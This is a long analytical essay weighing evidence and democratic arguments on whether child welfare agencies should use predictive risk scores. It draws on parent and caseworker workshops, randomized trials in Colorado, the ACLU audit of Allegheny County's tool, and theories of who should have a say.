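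Refusals differ in autonomy, which is whether people refuse individually or together, and in time, which is whether they act before or after the harm. In 2019 IBM released about a million photographs of people for training facial recognition software. Anyone who found out could ask IBM to remove a picture, but first had to send the company a copy of that exact picture. This refusal was individual and came after the photographs were released. The same year, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition, which protected residents collectively and in advance.

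A refusal has power to the extent that it changes what happens next. After removing one person's photograph, IBM could still use everyone else's. First Nations organisations in Canada achieved much more. In 1998 they drew up principles for controlling data about their communities, which they used to design and run their own national health survey.

People who refuse have to give things up. When the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from companies that collect data, she paid for everything in cash, built her own phone and lost touch with some relatives. Some groups take on this burden for others. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, for example, sued the Los Angeles police for records about people and neighbourhoods on police lists, which it could then use to help the people affected.

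Suppose a New York mother learned about her family's score and asked ACS to delete it. She would be acting alone, after the agency had already used the score, and the tool would stay in place for everyone else. She might also fear that a caseworker would find the request suspicious. A panel of parents who could block a tool before its launch would act together, before the agency used any scores, and its decision would apply to every family. No parent would have to identify herself to her own caseworker.

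Zong and Matias's framework for comparing refusals can help parents choose an effective method, but it can't be used to determine whether a refusal is justified or whether those parents may also refuse on behalf of others who want the tool.

### What 35 people said about predictive models

The workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues are the best evidence here of what people say when the discussion goes beyond a tool's design. Each workshop lasted about 90 minutes on Zoom and had four to seven participants, who received $50 each. The researchers recruited 23 people through an online form sent to contacts who worked in child protective services or taught social work, and another 13 through an organisation for affected parents in the northeastern United States. The results cover 35 people because the researchers excluded one who attended only part of a workshop.

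Fourteen participants said they were affected parents, and 20 had worked for a child welfare agency or studied child social work. Some belonged to both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were for parents only, to reduce conflicts and power imbalances.

The researchers began with a ten-minute explanation of how predictive models work. The group then spent an hour on three questions:

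- What would an ideal system for protecting children try to achieve?
- What are the pros and cons of predictive risk models?
- How should workers and interventions look in an ideal system?

In the last 20 minutes, participants each wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agency. Each person shared two, and the group discussed them and made a joint list, without having to agree on everything. Two of the three questions did not mention models, so people could easily say that the real problem was something other than the models.

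Participants also filled in a short survey before and after the workshop. Of the 32 who responded, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six participants did not trust the child welfare system to make unbiased decisions, and only one did.

The survey, reproduced in an appendix, asked people how far they agreed with statements about trust, outcomes and fairness. Neither it nor the three discussion questions asked for a plain yes or no on whether the tools should exist. The discussions left room to reject the models outright, and the researchers report that most participants opposed them, but they don't say how many would have refused them. The survey answers don't show this either, because a person may doubt that a tool will improve outcomes and still not mind if a county tries it.

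Another difficulty is that, according to the appendix, almost nobody's answers changed after the workshop, yet 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement on the statement about outcomes. If that number is right, the reported result must come from the second survey, because it includes only 8 neutral people. All 19 people who disagreed would then have been neutral 90 minutes earlier. They may have learned something important, or the explanation and the other participants may have swayed them. The researchers say they tried to avoid influencing anyone, and most participants said the workshop had barely changed their views.

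### What they wanted instead

Participants proposed many alternatives that needed little or no technology. Several wanted governments to give money directly to families, and one mother said the money spent on building models could pay for housing. Allegheny County had paid its developers more than $1 million. If that were split among 1,000 families, each would get about $1,000 once, so the case for cash depends more on what agencies spend on services. ACS spends over $300 million a year on preventive services, such as parenting classes and therapy.

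Others wanted better training and pay for caseworkers, smaller caseloads and decisions made by teams. Some called for changes to the laws on reporting suspected neglect. Some preferred checklists to predictive models, but others said workers often manipulated checklists to get the answer they wanted.

Some participants wanted to use the data to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and the agency itself instead of families. Two suggested an algorithm for people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers. It would flag cases where a family needed another service instead of a call to the hotline.

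The most radical proposal was to abolish the child welfare system and start again. In one workshop, all four participants, who worked in child protective services, agreed this would be best. Some parents who strongly criticised the system disagreed and wanted a much smaller, reformed one. People's opinions about the agency also did not predict their opinions about the models. One parent wanted to reform the agency but abolish the models, while two of the workers wanted to abolish the agency but still saw a place for the models.

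A minority thought the models could do some good. One licensing official said larger reforms would take time, and in the meantime a model with the right data might reduce workers' subjective bias. Three others saw small benefits if broader changes came too. Some participants would have allowed models used to offer families services but not models used to trigger investigations. Others feared that offers of help would become another form of surveillance. Many opponents suggested conditions in case agencies kept the tools anyway, including regular checks for racial bias, a ban on using zip codes and more control for affected families.

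### How much weight the workshops can bear

The researchers recruited partly through networks of critics, which is an obvious objection to their findings. The parents' organisation that supplied 13 participants also trained parent advocates, and two other participants were doctoral students who studied public algorithms. But 23 people came through the form sent to contacts in child protective services and schools of social work, and workers often agreed with parents. Stapleton and colleagues were surprised by how critical the workers were, and acknowledge that people with strong views may have been more likely to volunteer.

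The researchers also state that they recruited few people who had been fostered or adopted, whose views might differ. They excluded anyone under 18, and whether parents can speak for children is a separate dispute. The participants came from different places with different agencies, so the researchers do not claim that this group represents any particular community.

These limits mean the 19 out of 32 can't be treated as a poll, but they matter less for the reasons people gave. If a mother lost her child after calling a domestic violence hotline, that harm is real regardless of how the researchers found her. A county that wanted to know whether its own families would refuse a tool would still have to ask them.

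How families are asked about a tool would matter. Stapleton and colleagues contrast their study with *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, for which Brown and colleagues (2019) worked with a child welfare agency that was developing a model. They presented workers and community members with scenarios about specific design choices. Those participants also distrusted the system, worried about biased workers and data, and felt uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions. Brown and colleagues suggested more transparency and better communication in response. Stapleton and colleagues heard similar worries, in stronger terms, and concluded that agencies should not use the models at all. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both studies, so hostility between rival groups of researchers can't fully explain the difference.

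Brown and colleagues worked with a partner that could act on their findings but had already chosen to build a model. Stapleton and colleagues were free to question whether to build one, though they admit that agencies have no reason to listen to them. Stapleton and colleagues recommend that researchers stay independent and work with parents' and workers' groups, which can put pressure on an agency from outside.

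## The case for building the tool and improving it

Many child welfare agencies, and the researchers who build models for them, argue that a county cannot avoid harm by refusing a risk score. Its staff must still decide whether to send an investigator after each hotline call that the law leaves to their judgment, and a mistake either way hurts somebody. If a score would lead staff to make fewer mistakes, a county that refuses it is choosing to make more of them. On this view, the county should build the tool, measure its effects and keep correcting it.

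### Mistakes without a score

American agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging maltreatment, and staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. *Better Together?*, by the economists Grimon and Mills, examined California investigations from 2014 to 2019 and found that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that nobody investigated. This suggests that screeners dismiss many calls about children who are in danger or soon will be, though some of those earlier reports may have given little reason for concern.

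Screeners also make different decisions about similar cases. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely to choose an investigation, even after accounting for the risk score and other features of the case. A family's chance of being investigated therefore depends partly on who handles the call. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) argue that this undermines the rule of law, because an official's personal tendencies should not determine how the state treats someone.

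Critics of the models accept much of this. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that caseworkers vary widely in how they judge a family's risk and have spent less than two years in their jobs on average. The researchers worry that a model trained on their decisions could amplify the caseworkers' biases. Outside child welfare, Amsterdam found biases among its human caseworkers when it tested a model for detecting welfare fraud.

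Experience may not correct these mistakes, because screeners rarely find out whether they were right. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that before Allegheny County introduced its tool, screeners made recommendations without learning what then happened to the families.

In many places, the alternative to a predictive model is a checklist. About two thirds of American states use a version of Structured Decision Making, in which workers answer set questions and add up points. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2018 California study that compared one of these checklists with a predictive model. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model rated riskiest, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of a same-sized group with the highest checklist scores.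 The model was clearly better at predicting what the agency would do, but the comparison can't show that workers would make better decisions with it.

Supporters also have a point that a workshop of parents may give too little weight to the children who would be harmed by rejecting the tool. Parents can describe what an investigation did to their family, but these children can't speak up, because nobody knows in advance which calls a screener without the tool will wrongly dismiss. This argument works only if the tool prevents some of those mistakes and the county would otherwise change nothing. A county that rejected the tool could still hire more screeners or train them better.

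### Fewer injuries in a Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested the claim about child safety in Larimer County, Colorado, between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

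The researchers judged the results by statewide hospital records, which avoids the problem of counting an agency's own decisions as evidence of harm, as many evaluations of these tools do. When teams could see the score, children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. They also did slightly better (0.05 standard deviations) on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment.

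The statistical evidence is suggestive. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in injuries in about 7 percent of trials, and one at least as large as the difference in the index in about 5 percent. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They had also not planned the test that found a 60 percent fall in the share of children with the most extreme index values. But all six kinds of visit became less common. And when a technical problem hid scores that workers should have seen, those children did about as well as the ones in the control group, as we would expect if the score was making the difference.

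Workers who saw the scores chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate those with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and found more discussion of family structure and of recent changes in a family's circumstances. They suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. If so, a short written summary of that history might have some of the same benefit without ranking families, but the trial did not test one.

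The trial's evidence on race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores. The rates were comparable when teams could see it. Gaps in hospital outcomes also appeared to shrink, but Grimon and Mills can't rule out chance. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but they have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software. Allegheny County's 2024 summary reported, based on a 2022 version of the paper, that the tool had cut the gap in injury hospitalisations between Black and white children by 56 percent.

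### Results in other places

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors use a risk score to decide which cases need closer attention. With the score, staff placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The evaluation found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

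An agency would call this better targeting. A parent who thinks the agency already removes too many children might see the extra placements as the harm the tool does. The fall in later reports supports the agency's view, although part of it could be because children in foster care are no longer living in the homes that neighbours or teachers worried about.

In a large western county, a technical limitation let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to study the scores' effects, drawing on about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. They found that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to handle some other cases less intrusively. It made no difference to higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. These results may somewhat reassure people who fear that scores will send investigators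 to more homes, but the tool appears to do little for children whom screeners miss.

Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (2024) looked at 121 counties in eight states and found that agencies using predictive tools during investigations confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. Fewer confirmations could mean that fewer children were harmed or that investigators reached different conclusions about the same harm.

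The Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds much of this work, summarised the research in an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026). It concluded that trials and other studies indicate a potential to improve child safety, save workers time and reduce disparities. "Potential" is about right for safety, for which the Larimer trial is the most direct evidence. The time savings look small. In a trial in Douglas County, Colorado, Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that a score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, but the pandemic disrupted the study and they could not tell whether children were any safer.

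### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny is a better place than Larimer to study race, because about half of its reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that the county could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by 1.7 points or about half, although this estimate is less certain.

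A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make anyone better off, since staff could achieve it by investigating white families for no good reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of mistake before and after the tool arrived:

| Share of reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child was removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
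| Investigated, but no allegation was substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both mistakes became less common for both groups. Missed cases fell by about 3 per 1,000 reports in each group. Unsubstantiated investigations fell by 18 percent, but they rose among reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. A general trend is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Missed cases cannot be checked this way, because the county never dismisses reports of abuse. Both measures also depend on the judgment of investigators and courts.

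Another evaluation of the tool, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, shows why such checks matter. They found that the county opened 20 percent fewer cases for families it could score and choose whether to investigate, but cases fell by a similar amount among abuse reports the tool could not affect. The county accepts that this result is inconclusive.

The overall racial gap in investigations also widened again in later years. The gap stayed smaller for families with the highest scores, whom the software sends to investigation by default. But the tool mainly increased investigations of that group, so part of the narrowing may come from investigating more high-risk white families. That would not satisfy people who want the agency to investigate fewer families altogether. Vaithianathan also led the tool's development, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead a wider research programme on such tools. The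 paper appeared in an academic journal, but an independent team should check results this important.

### What the auditors found

Researchers from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, audited the tool in 2023 using records from the county. They calculated that its rules would label 33 percent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 percent of other households. Much of the difference came from giving the whole household the label of its highest-scoring child. Black and other families received most individual child scores at similar rates. Larger households are more likely to include a high-scoring child, but Black households still scored higher than other households of the same size.

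These findings are compatible with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who measured how staff decisions changed after the county began using the tool. The auditors instead measured how the tool labels families. A tool can label Black families high risk more often than others and still narrow the gap in investigations, if screeners treated the two groups even more differently without it. The labels matter to the families, but they aren't enough to determine whether the county would do better without the tool.

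The auditors also retrained the model without some of its most disputed data. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a child who was later removed than to one who was not. That chance was 73.9 percent for the full model. It was 73.7 percent without juvenile probation records, and also 73.7 percent without variables recording whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Leaving out behavioural health records also made little difference.

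This supports improving the tool, because the county could drop the "ever" variables and stop penalising people for old records with almost no loss of accuracy. But doing so would only slightly reduce the racial disparity. Among households with at least five people on the report, the model would recommend investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without the "ever" variables, the gap would shrink from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

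The auditors twice asked the county to comment on their findings and had received no comments when they published. They worked mostly with a version of the model that the county had since replaced, but they believed several of the design choices they criticised were still in use.

### When workers disregard the score

A score can prevent mistakes only if it affects what workers do. Wildeman and three co-authors studied transcripts from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Only some of the teams could see the scores. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and in both the team became more willing to look into the report. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with the decisions.

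When workers disagreed with a score, they usually found a reason to discount it. They said it relied too much on the past or gave too much weight to one factor, such as a parent's drinking. They also pointed out, correctly, that it did not take the new report into account. For example, one team dismissed a report of neglect with a score of 19 because the child had food and soap and had got home from school. These can be good reasons, but people can also use them to defend a decision they have already made.

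Timing may partly explain the difference from Larimer County. Douglas County told teams to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached an initial view. In Larimer, workers usually looked it up after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. A score seen before people make up their minds is more likely to change what they discuss. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody randomly assigned the two procedures, but an agency could test whether changing the timing is an improvement.

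Screeners' independence from the score is also a safeguard. In the Allegheny tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. However, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for these errors. Developers who count on human oversight therefore can't assume that experienced staff will provide it. They also face a trade-off, because the more freely workers override the tool, the smaller its benefits are likely to be.

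### A stricter test in England

For *Machine Learning in Children's Services* (2020), the British research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care built models for four English local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a case that social workers had closed would return and become more serious. The researchers set a standard for success before seeing the results, and none of the models met it. On average, the models missed four out of every five children at risk. When they identified a child as at risk, they were wrong about six times in ten.

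The American tools are not obviously more precise. A child with the top score of 20 had a 48 percent chance of removal within two years in Larimer County and a 35 percent chance in Douglas County. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the English ones, because the outcomes and the groups of children differ. But they suggest that people reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different standards. The English researchers asked whether a model was accurate enough to be useful, while American supporters ask whether staff do better with it than without it.

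The American question, whether a model makes fewer mistakes than screeners do, is closer to the decision that a county faces. A model that is wrong half the time could still be an improvement if screeners are wrong more often. The English pilots can't be used to test this, because no social worker used the models on real cases. But the English researchers had committed themselves to a result that would count as failure, which is an advantage because it is much harder to show that a tool has failed if its supporters can always propose another version.

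### Flaws that better models may not fix

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that some flaws are inherent in making decisions based on predictions of people's futures. They examined eight applications, including the Allegheny tool, and concluded that their criticisms applied to all eight and that redesign would not easily fix the flaws.

Four of their criticisms are especially relevant to a hotline:

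- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A child may be at high risk of removal and yet gain nothing from another investigation.
- Developers often predict a proxy, such as removal, instead of the harm they care about.
- There are limits to how well anyone can predict what will happen in a person's life, even with a great deal of data.
- People need a way to challenge decisions about them, but providing one takes time and money, which reduces the efficiency that made the tool attractive.

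Modellers have a partial reply to the first two objections. In the Larimer trial, workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think they also considered whether an investigation would help, which the model could not do. Children with higher scores also later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so the model, though trained on removals, had learned something about harm. This reply depends on workers keeping their discretion. It would not justify forcing them to follow the score, which Grimon and Mills estimate would probably do worse.

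The modellers also reply more generally that people have many of the same flaws. Families can't easily challenge a screener's hunch either, and many never learn that someone reported them. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore say the relevant question for policymakers is whether algorithms worsen disparities compared with the human systems they replace. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a tool merely because it is imperfect. It is less convincing when a model introduces problems of its own. For example, one design choice can affect every similar family in the county, whereas different screeners make different mistakes. But a consistent mistake is easier to find, as the auditors showed.

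Wang and colleagues would require developers to show that their tools are not harmful, instead of expecting critics to prove harm. A county could accept that burden and still build a tool, but it would need to run a trial like Larimer's before relying on the score and be prepared for a disappointing result.

### Consultation about a tool that is going ahead

People who want to improve a tool have good reasons to consult families, who may notice errors developers miss. But an agency that has already decided it needs a model will tend to treat objections as suggestions for the next version.

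Allegheny County sought outside criticism earlier and more openly than many agencies. It commissioned an ethical analysis, published in 2017, that called predictive tools "more accurate than any alternative" but warned that people might be unable to keep their records out of the system. The county began using the tool's second version in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Two peer reviewers commented on drafts of a department evaluation published the next year.

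The county later asked researchers from several disciplines to review the ethics of a risk-scoring system it planned to deploy. One of the three contributions, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Draft Ethical Report* (2020), warned against romanticising either human judgment or statistical prediction, and recommended finding ways for each to offset the other's weaknesses. It did not focus on whether the system would protect children better than other proven interventions, which was a reasonable limit for a specialist in technology policy. But parents in the workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues often wanted to discuss that question.

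The county thought those participants lacked important information. In its 2024 summary, it noted that nobody had shown them evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about the child welfare system in general. This criticism of the workshops is partly fair, but the three evaluations the county cites on racial gaps date from December 2022 or later, so participants could not have seen them. An earlier evaluation had also examined disparities, however.

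Even the staff who used the tool had trouble influencing it. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners did not know which data went into the scores. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to work out how it behaved, and some felt that the county discounted their feedback. Families who never see their scores are unlikely to have more influence through the same process than staff who use the tool every day.

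The federal government is now paying more agencies to adopt predictive tools. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to compete for funding (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). It planned to make ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each for three-year projects starting at the end of September. An assistant secretary said counties had tested promising uses and the government wanted to help states expand them.

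The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires recipients to "design, implement, and test" predictive strategies and expects them to engage families and community stakeholders in "design and oversight". Oversight could in principle include a power to stop the project, but applicants do not have to offer one. They must explain how they will recalibrate the model and sustain key elements of the project after federal funding ends. The project narrative instructions do not require them to say what result would lead them to abandon the project.

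Federal officials review and approve plans before a project begins, and they can take enforcement action if an agency violates the terms. The funding rules could complicate research on race. They bar spending on diversity and equity activities, including research, to the extent that the law permits, yet they require applicants to describe their experience dealing with equity and bias in predictive tools.

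Someone who supports a tool because it prevents mistakes should want to stop using it if it doesn't. An agency could therefore follow the English researchers and define failure before it began. It might decide to withdraw the score if injuries did not fall within two years, or if needless investigations rose. Families could help choose these conditions and might add some that no trial has measured, such as whether parents become more afraid to ask for help. The agency would still make the final decision, but it would have to explain itself if it kept a tool that had failed a test it agreed to in advance.

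## The case that elected bodies should decide after hearing families

On the third view, a county council or state legislature should decide whether an agency may use a risk score, after hearing from the families the agency would score. Supporters can argue that the families who take part in consultations don't represent everyone the tool affects, that other people also have a stake in it, and that voters can remove a councillor but not a workshop participant. Each claim has some truth but also raises a difficulty for elected bodies.

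### Who is missing from the consultation

Stapleton and colleagues reported the views of 35 people. One had been in foster care and one was an adoptee. The five who said that no agency had ever investigated them were all professionals, such as a caseworker and a therapist. Nobody took part simply as a parent whom the agency had never contacted.

These gaps matter because parents' interests can conflict with children's. A parent wants to avoid a needless investigation, while a child who is being hurt at home needs someone to find out. Children also have an interest in staying with a parent who is struggling but not dangerous, so nobody can assume children would support the tool.

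Researchers have hardly asked children in care about predictive tools. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study of one agency, covered only caseworkers and listed foster children among the people whose views still needed study. The closest British work is about related subjects. *We can connect* (Larkins, Crook and colleagues, 2023) drew on a study in which children and young people with experience of care identified longstanding problems in social work and recommended improvements. It used a digital resource from that study to consider how social workers might use technology in future.

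The Children's Information Project came closer to the data that risk models use. At a workshop in North Yorkshire, three care leavers discussed how well administrative records reflected their experience of care. The project wanted to hear from people who don't attend the usual forums. A student project by Salsinha at University College London set out to ask care-experienced young people about AI in social care, including tools that transcribe social workers' sessions. No published study appears to have asked young people in care whether agencies should use risk scores.

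One objection is that a council has the same gap as a panel. Nobody under 18 votes for its members, and in most of the United States neither do parents who aren't citizens. A county could fill some of the panel's gaps by reserving seats for adults who grew up in foster care and for lawyers who represent children. It could also survey parents outside the system, as Edwards, Gillies and Gorin did in a British project on attitudes to linking and analysing families' data. The gaps are therefore as good a reason to improve the panel as to give the decision to a council.

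Supporters of elected bodies can reply that councillors have a duty to the whole county, whereas a parent on a panel has no duty to anyone else's child. That difference is real, although councillors can easily neglect their duty to people who can't vote. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, gives children who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them. States must give that view weight according to the child's age and maturity. This is a right to advise, and a county could honour it under any of the three views.

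### Taxpayers, caseworkers and future children

Residents pay for a risk model, and caseworkers have to use it. Some workers in the 2022 workshops feared that if they overruled a high score and a child then died, the agency would blame them. A decision to adopt or reject a tool also affects children who aren't yet born and can't be included on any panel.

The wider public also has a stake, though a less direct one, in whether the agency works. In *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis* (2026), an issue of Zach Laris's newsletter on child welfare policy, Jill Duerr Berrick argues that an agency's authority to intervene in families depends both on law and on public confidence that its interventions are justified, its decisions are fair and it can protect children. If she is right, a county can't treat the tool as a matter only for the agency and the families it investigates.

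However, these stakes are very unequal. Allegheny County has about 1.2 million residents, so a $1 million tool costs each of them less than a dollar, while a parent under investigation may lose a child. An ordinary election gives each taxpayer and each parent one vote, and there are far more taxpayers than parents under investigation. The interests of taxpayers and caseworkers entitle them to a hearing, but those interests alone don't show that they should be able to outvote the families.

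### Affected or coerced?

Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who should have a say. One is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code that what touches all must have the approval of all. Warren (2017) explains that the principle is appealing because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control.

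The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who makes it. Robert Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could affect them. Robert Dahl, who popularised the modern version of the principle, anticipated the difficulty. He recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

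Dahl also worried that the principle would require a different electorate for each decision, since one resident of a city may care about schools and another about zoning. A separate electorate seems less strange for a hotline tool, because a panel of parents is an electorate for a single decision. Fung and Gray point out that parent-teacher associations already limit membership to the people with the most at stake.

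The narrower principle covers only people whom the state coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, applied it to immigration. According to *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, the argument starts from a commitment to individual autonomy and adds the premise that coercion requires democratic legitimation. The argument concludes that citizens may not settle border laws alone, because those laws coerce foreigners, whether or not the laws are just. By the same reasoning, an agency could not justify a risk score to the families it coerces merely by showing that the score was accurate.

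The philosopher David Miller argued that immigration controls are not coercive, because closing one country to a person leaves other options open. Abizadeh (2010) replied to him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Miller's defence would not help a child welfare agency, because a parent has no alternative when a court removes a child.

Suppose a neighbour hears shouting and phones the hotline about a five-year-old. The two principles give these results:

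| Person | All affected | All coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Included, with a very large stake | Included, since the agency can investigate and a court can remove the child |
| Child | Included, perhaps with the largest stake | Included, but someone else must speak for a child this young |
| Neighbour | Included, with a small stake as a taxpayer and caller | Depends on what counts as coercion |

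The neighbour is the hard case because the answer depends on what coercion means. If it means that an investigator comes to the door, only families under investigation have a claim. If it means living under a law that officials could enforce against you, the neighbour and almost every other resident have a claim too. Abizadeh needs the broader meaning, because he includes foreigners who never approach the border. A supporter of elected bodies can also use it, since it produces an electorate close to the one that already chooses the council, plus children and noncitizens. The apparently narrower principle therefore doesn't clearly favour a families' veto. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, think even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and would treat it as part of the all-affected principle.

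Neither principle determines how many votes each person should have. Angell and Huseby discuss whether a person's vote should carry more weight when a decision affects that person more. In a county with 100,000 adults, 2,000 of whom belong to families with a score, each of those 2,000 votes would have to count for more than 49 ordinary votes to outvote everyone else. Officials seem unlikely to agree on such a number. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions. A mother could then use most of hers on the hotline tool and none on zoning, and nobody would have to measure her stake.

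Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a warning sign. When a decision seriously harms people who have no influence over it, somebody should investigate whether the process is undemocratic. New York's scoring of parents without their knowledge would easily justify such an investigation. Whether those parents needed a veto, a public hearing or better legal rights would be a separate question.

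### Making elected bodies answerable

The best argument for an elected council is that it can reject a tool and fund an alternative, which a panel with only a veto cannot do. If the decision turns out badly, residents know which members voted for it and can vote against them. Workshop participants do not have to answer to the family if a child dies after a screener dismisses a call.

This works only if the council makes the decision, and often it doesn't. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants developed algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. When an agency buys a model as routine office software, voters have nobody to reward or punish for the decision.

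Legislation can close that gap. Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before an agency may use it. Stapleton and colleagues suggest similar laws that would also cover predictive risk models. Some councils have made such decisions without a general law. Amsterdam's council, for example, voted on the city's model for detecting welfare fraud. One mother in the workshops wanted parents to help write the laws as well as comment on tools, and an elected body could arrange that more easily than an agency.

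Even a council that votes in public may have little reason to worry about the affected families, because voters use the same ballot to judge councillors on taxes, roads and policing. Public accountability therefore helps prevent some bad decisions, such as wasting money on a tool that doesn't work, but it is less effective against a tool that most residents like and that harms a few hundred families.

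### Himmelreich's objections to wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that reformers should improve existing democratic institutions instead of adding new forms of participation for AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections to the calls for wider participation:

1. They rest on weak grounds, because they don't answer any real demand for democratic legitimacy.
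2. They duplicate existing efforts to govern AI.
3. Participation takes resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the calls.

He would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead.

Himmelreich's first two objections apply quite well to the hotline. He argues that AI pervasively affects people's lives only as part of an institution that already has the power to affect them. Allegheny County could send an investigator to a family's home long before it had a score. If the agency properly answers to elected officials, it isn't obvious why its software should need separate approval from anyone else.

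Wielinga and Buijsman reply that government risk tools meet Himmelreich's own tests for democratic control because the tools are coercive and far-reaching. They base their wider argument on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between domination and oppression. People are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no such power in return. Oppression includes arrangements that stop people from expressing their perspective where others will listen.

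Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a tool ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens, who had an indirect part in the choice. It could still oppress families whose views the government never heard or didn't take seriously. This concession brings them close to the third view. An elected body may decide, but it must first hear families and take their views seriously. This standard is demanding, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether a council considered an objection and rejected it or never considered it.

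Himmelreich's point about resources also applies to this kind of hearing. The most marginalised people often lack the time, money and freedom to organise, so those who turn up may be the better-off members of the group. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and find other ways to represent people who can't take part. Payment helps with lost wages and childcare, but a mother who is afraid to criticise the agency investigating her would also need a way to testify anonymously or through an advocate.

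Some evidence suggests that involvement matters to people even when it doesn't change the result. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and alter an algorithm's division of goods among them. People judged the process significantly fairer after having this control, although 80 percent of the groups left the division as it was. A step-by-step explanation of the algorithm did not have the same effect. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that they couldn't improve on the algorithm. The participants also had the power to change the division, so the study gives little support to a hearing at which families speak and officials decide.

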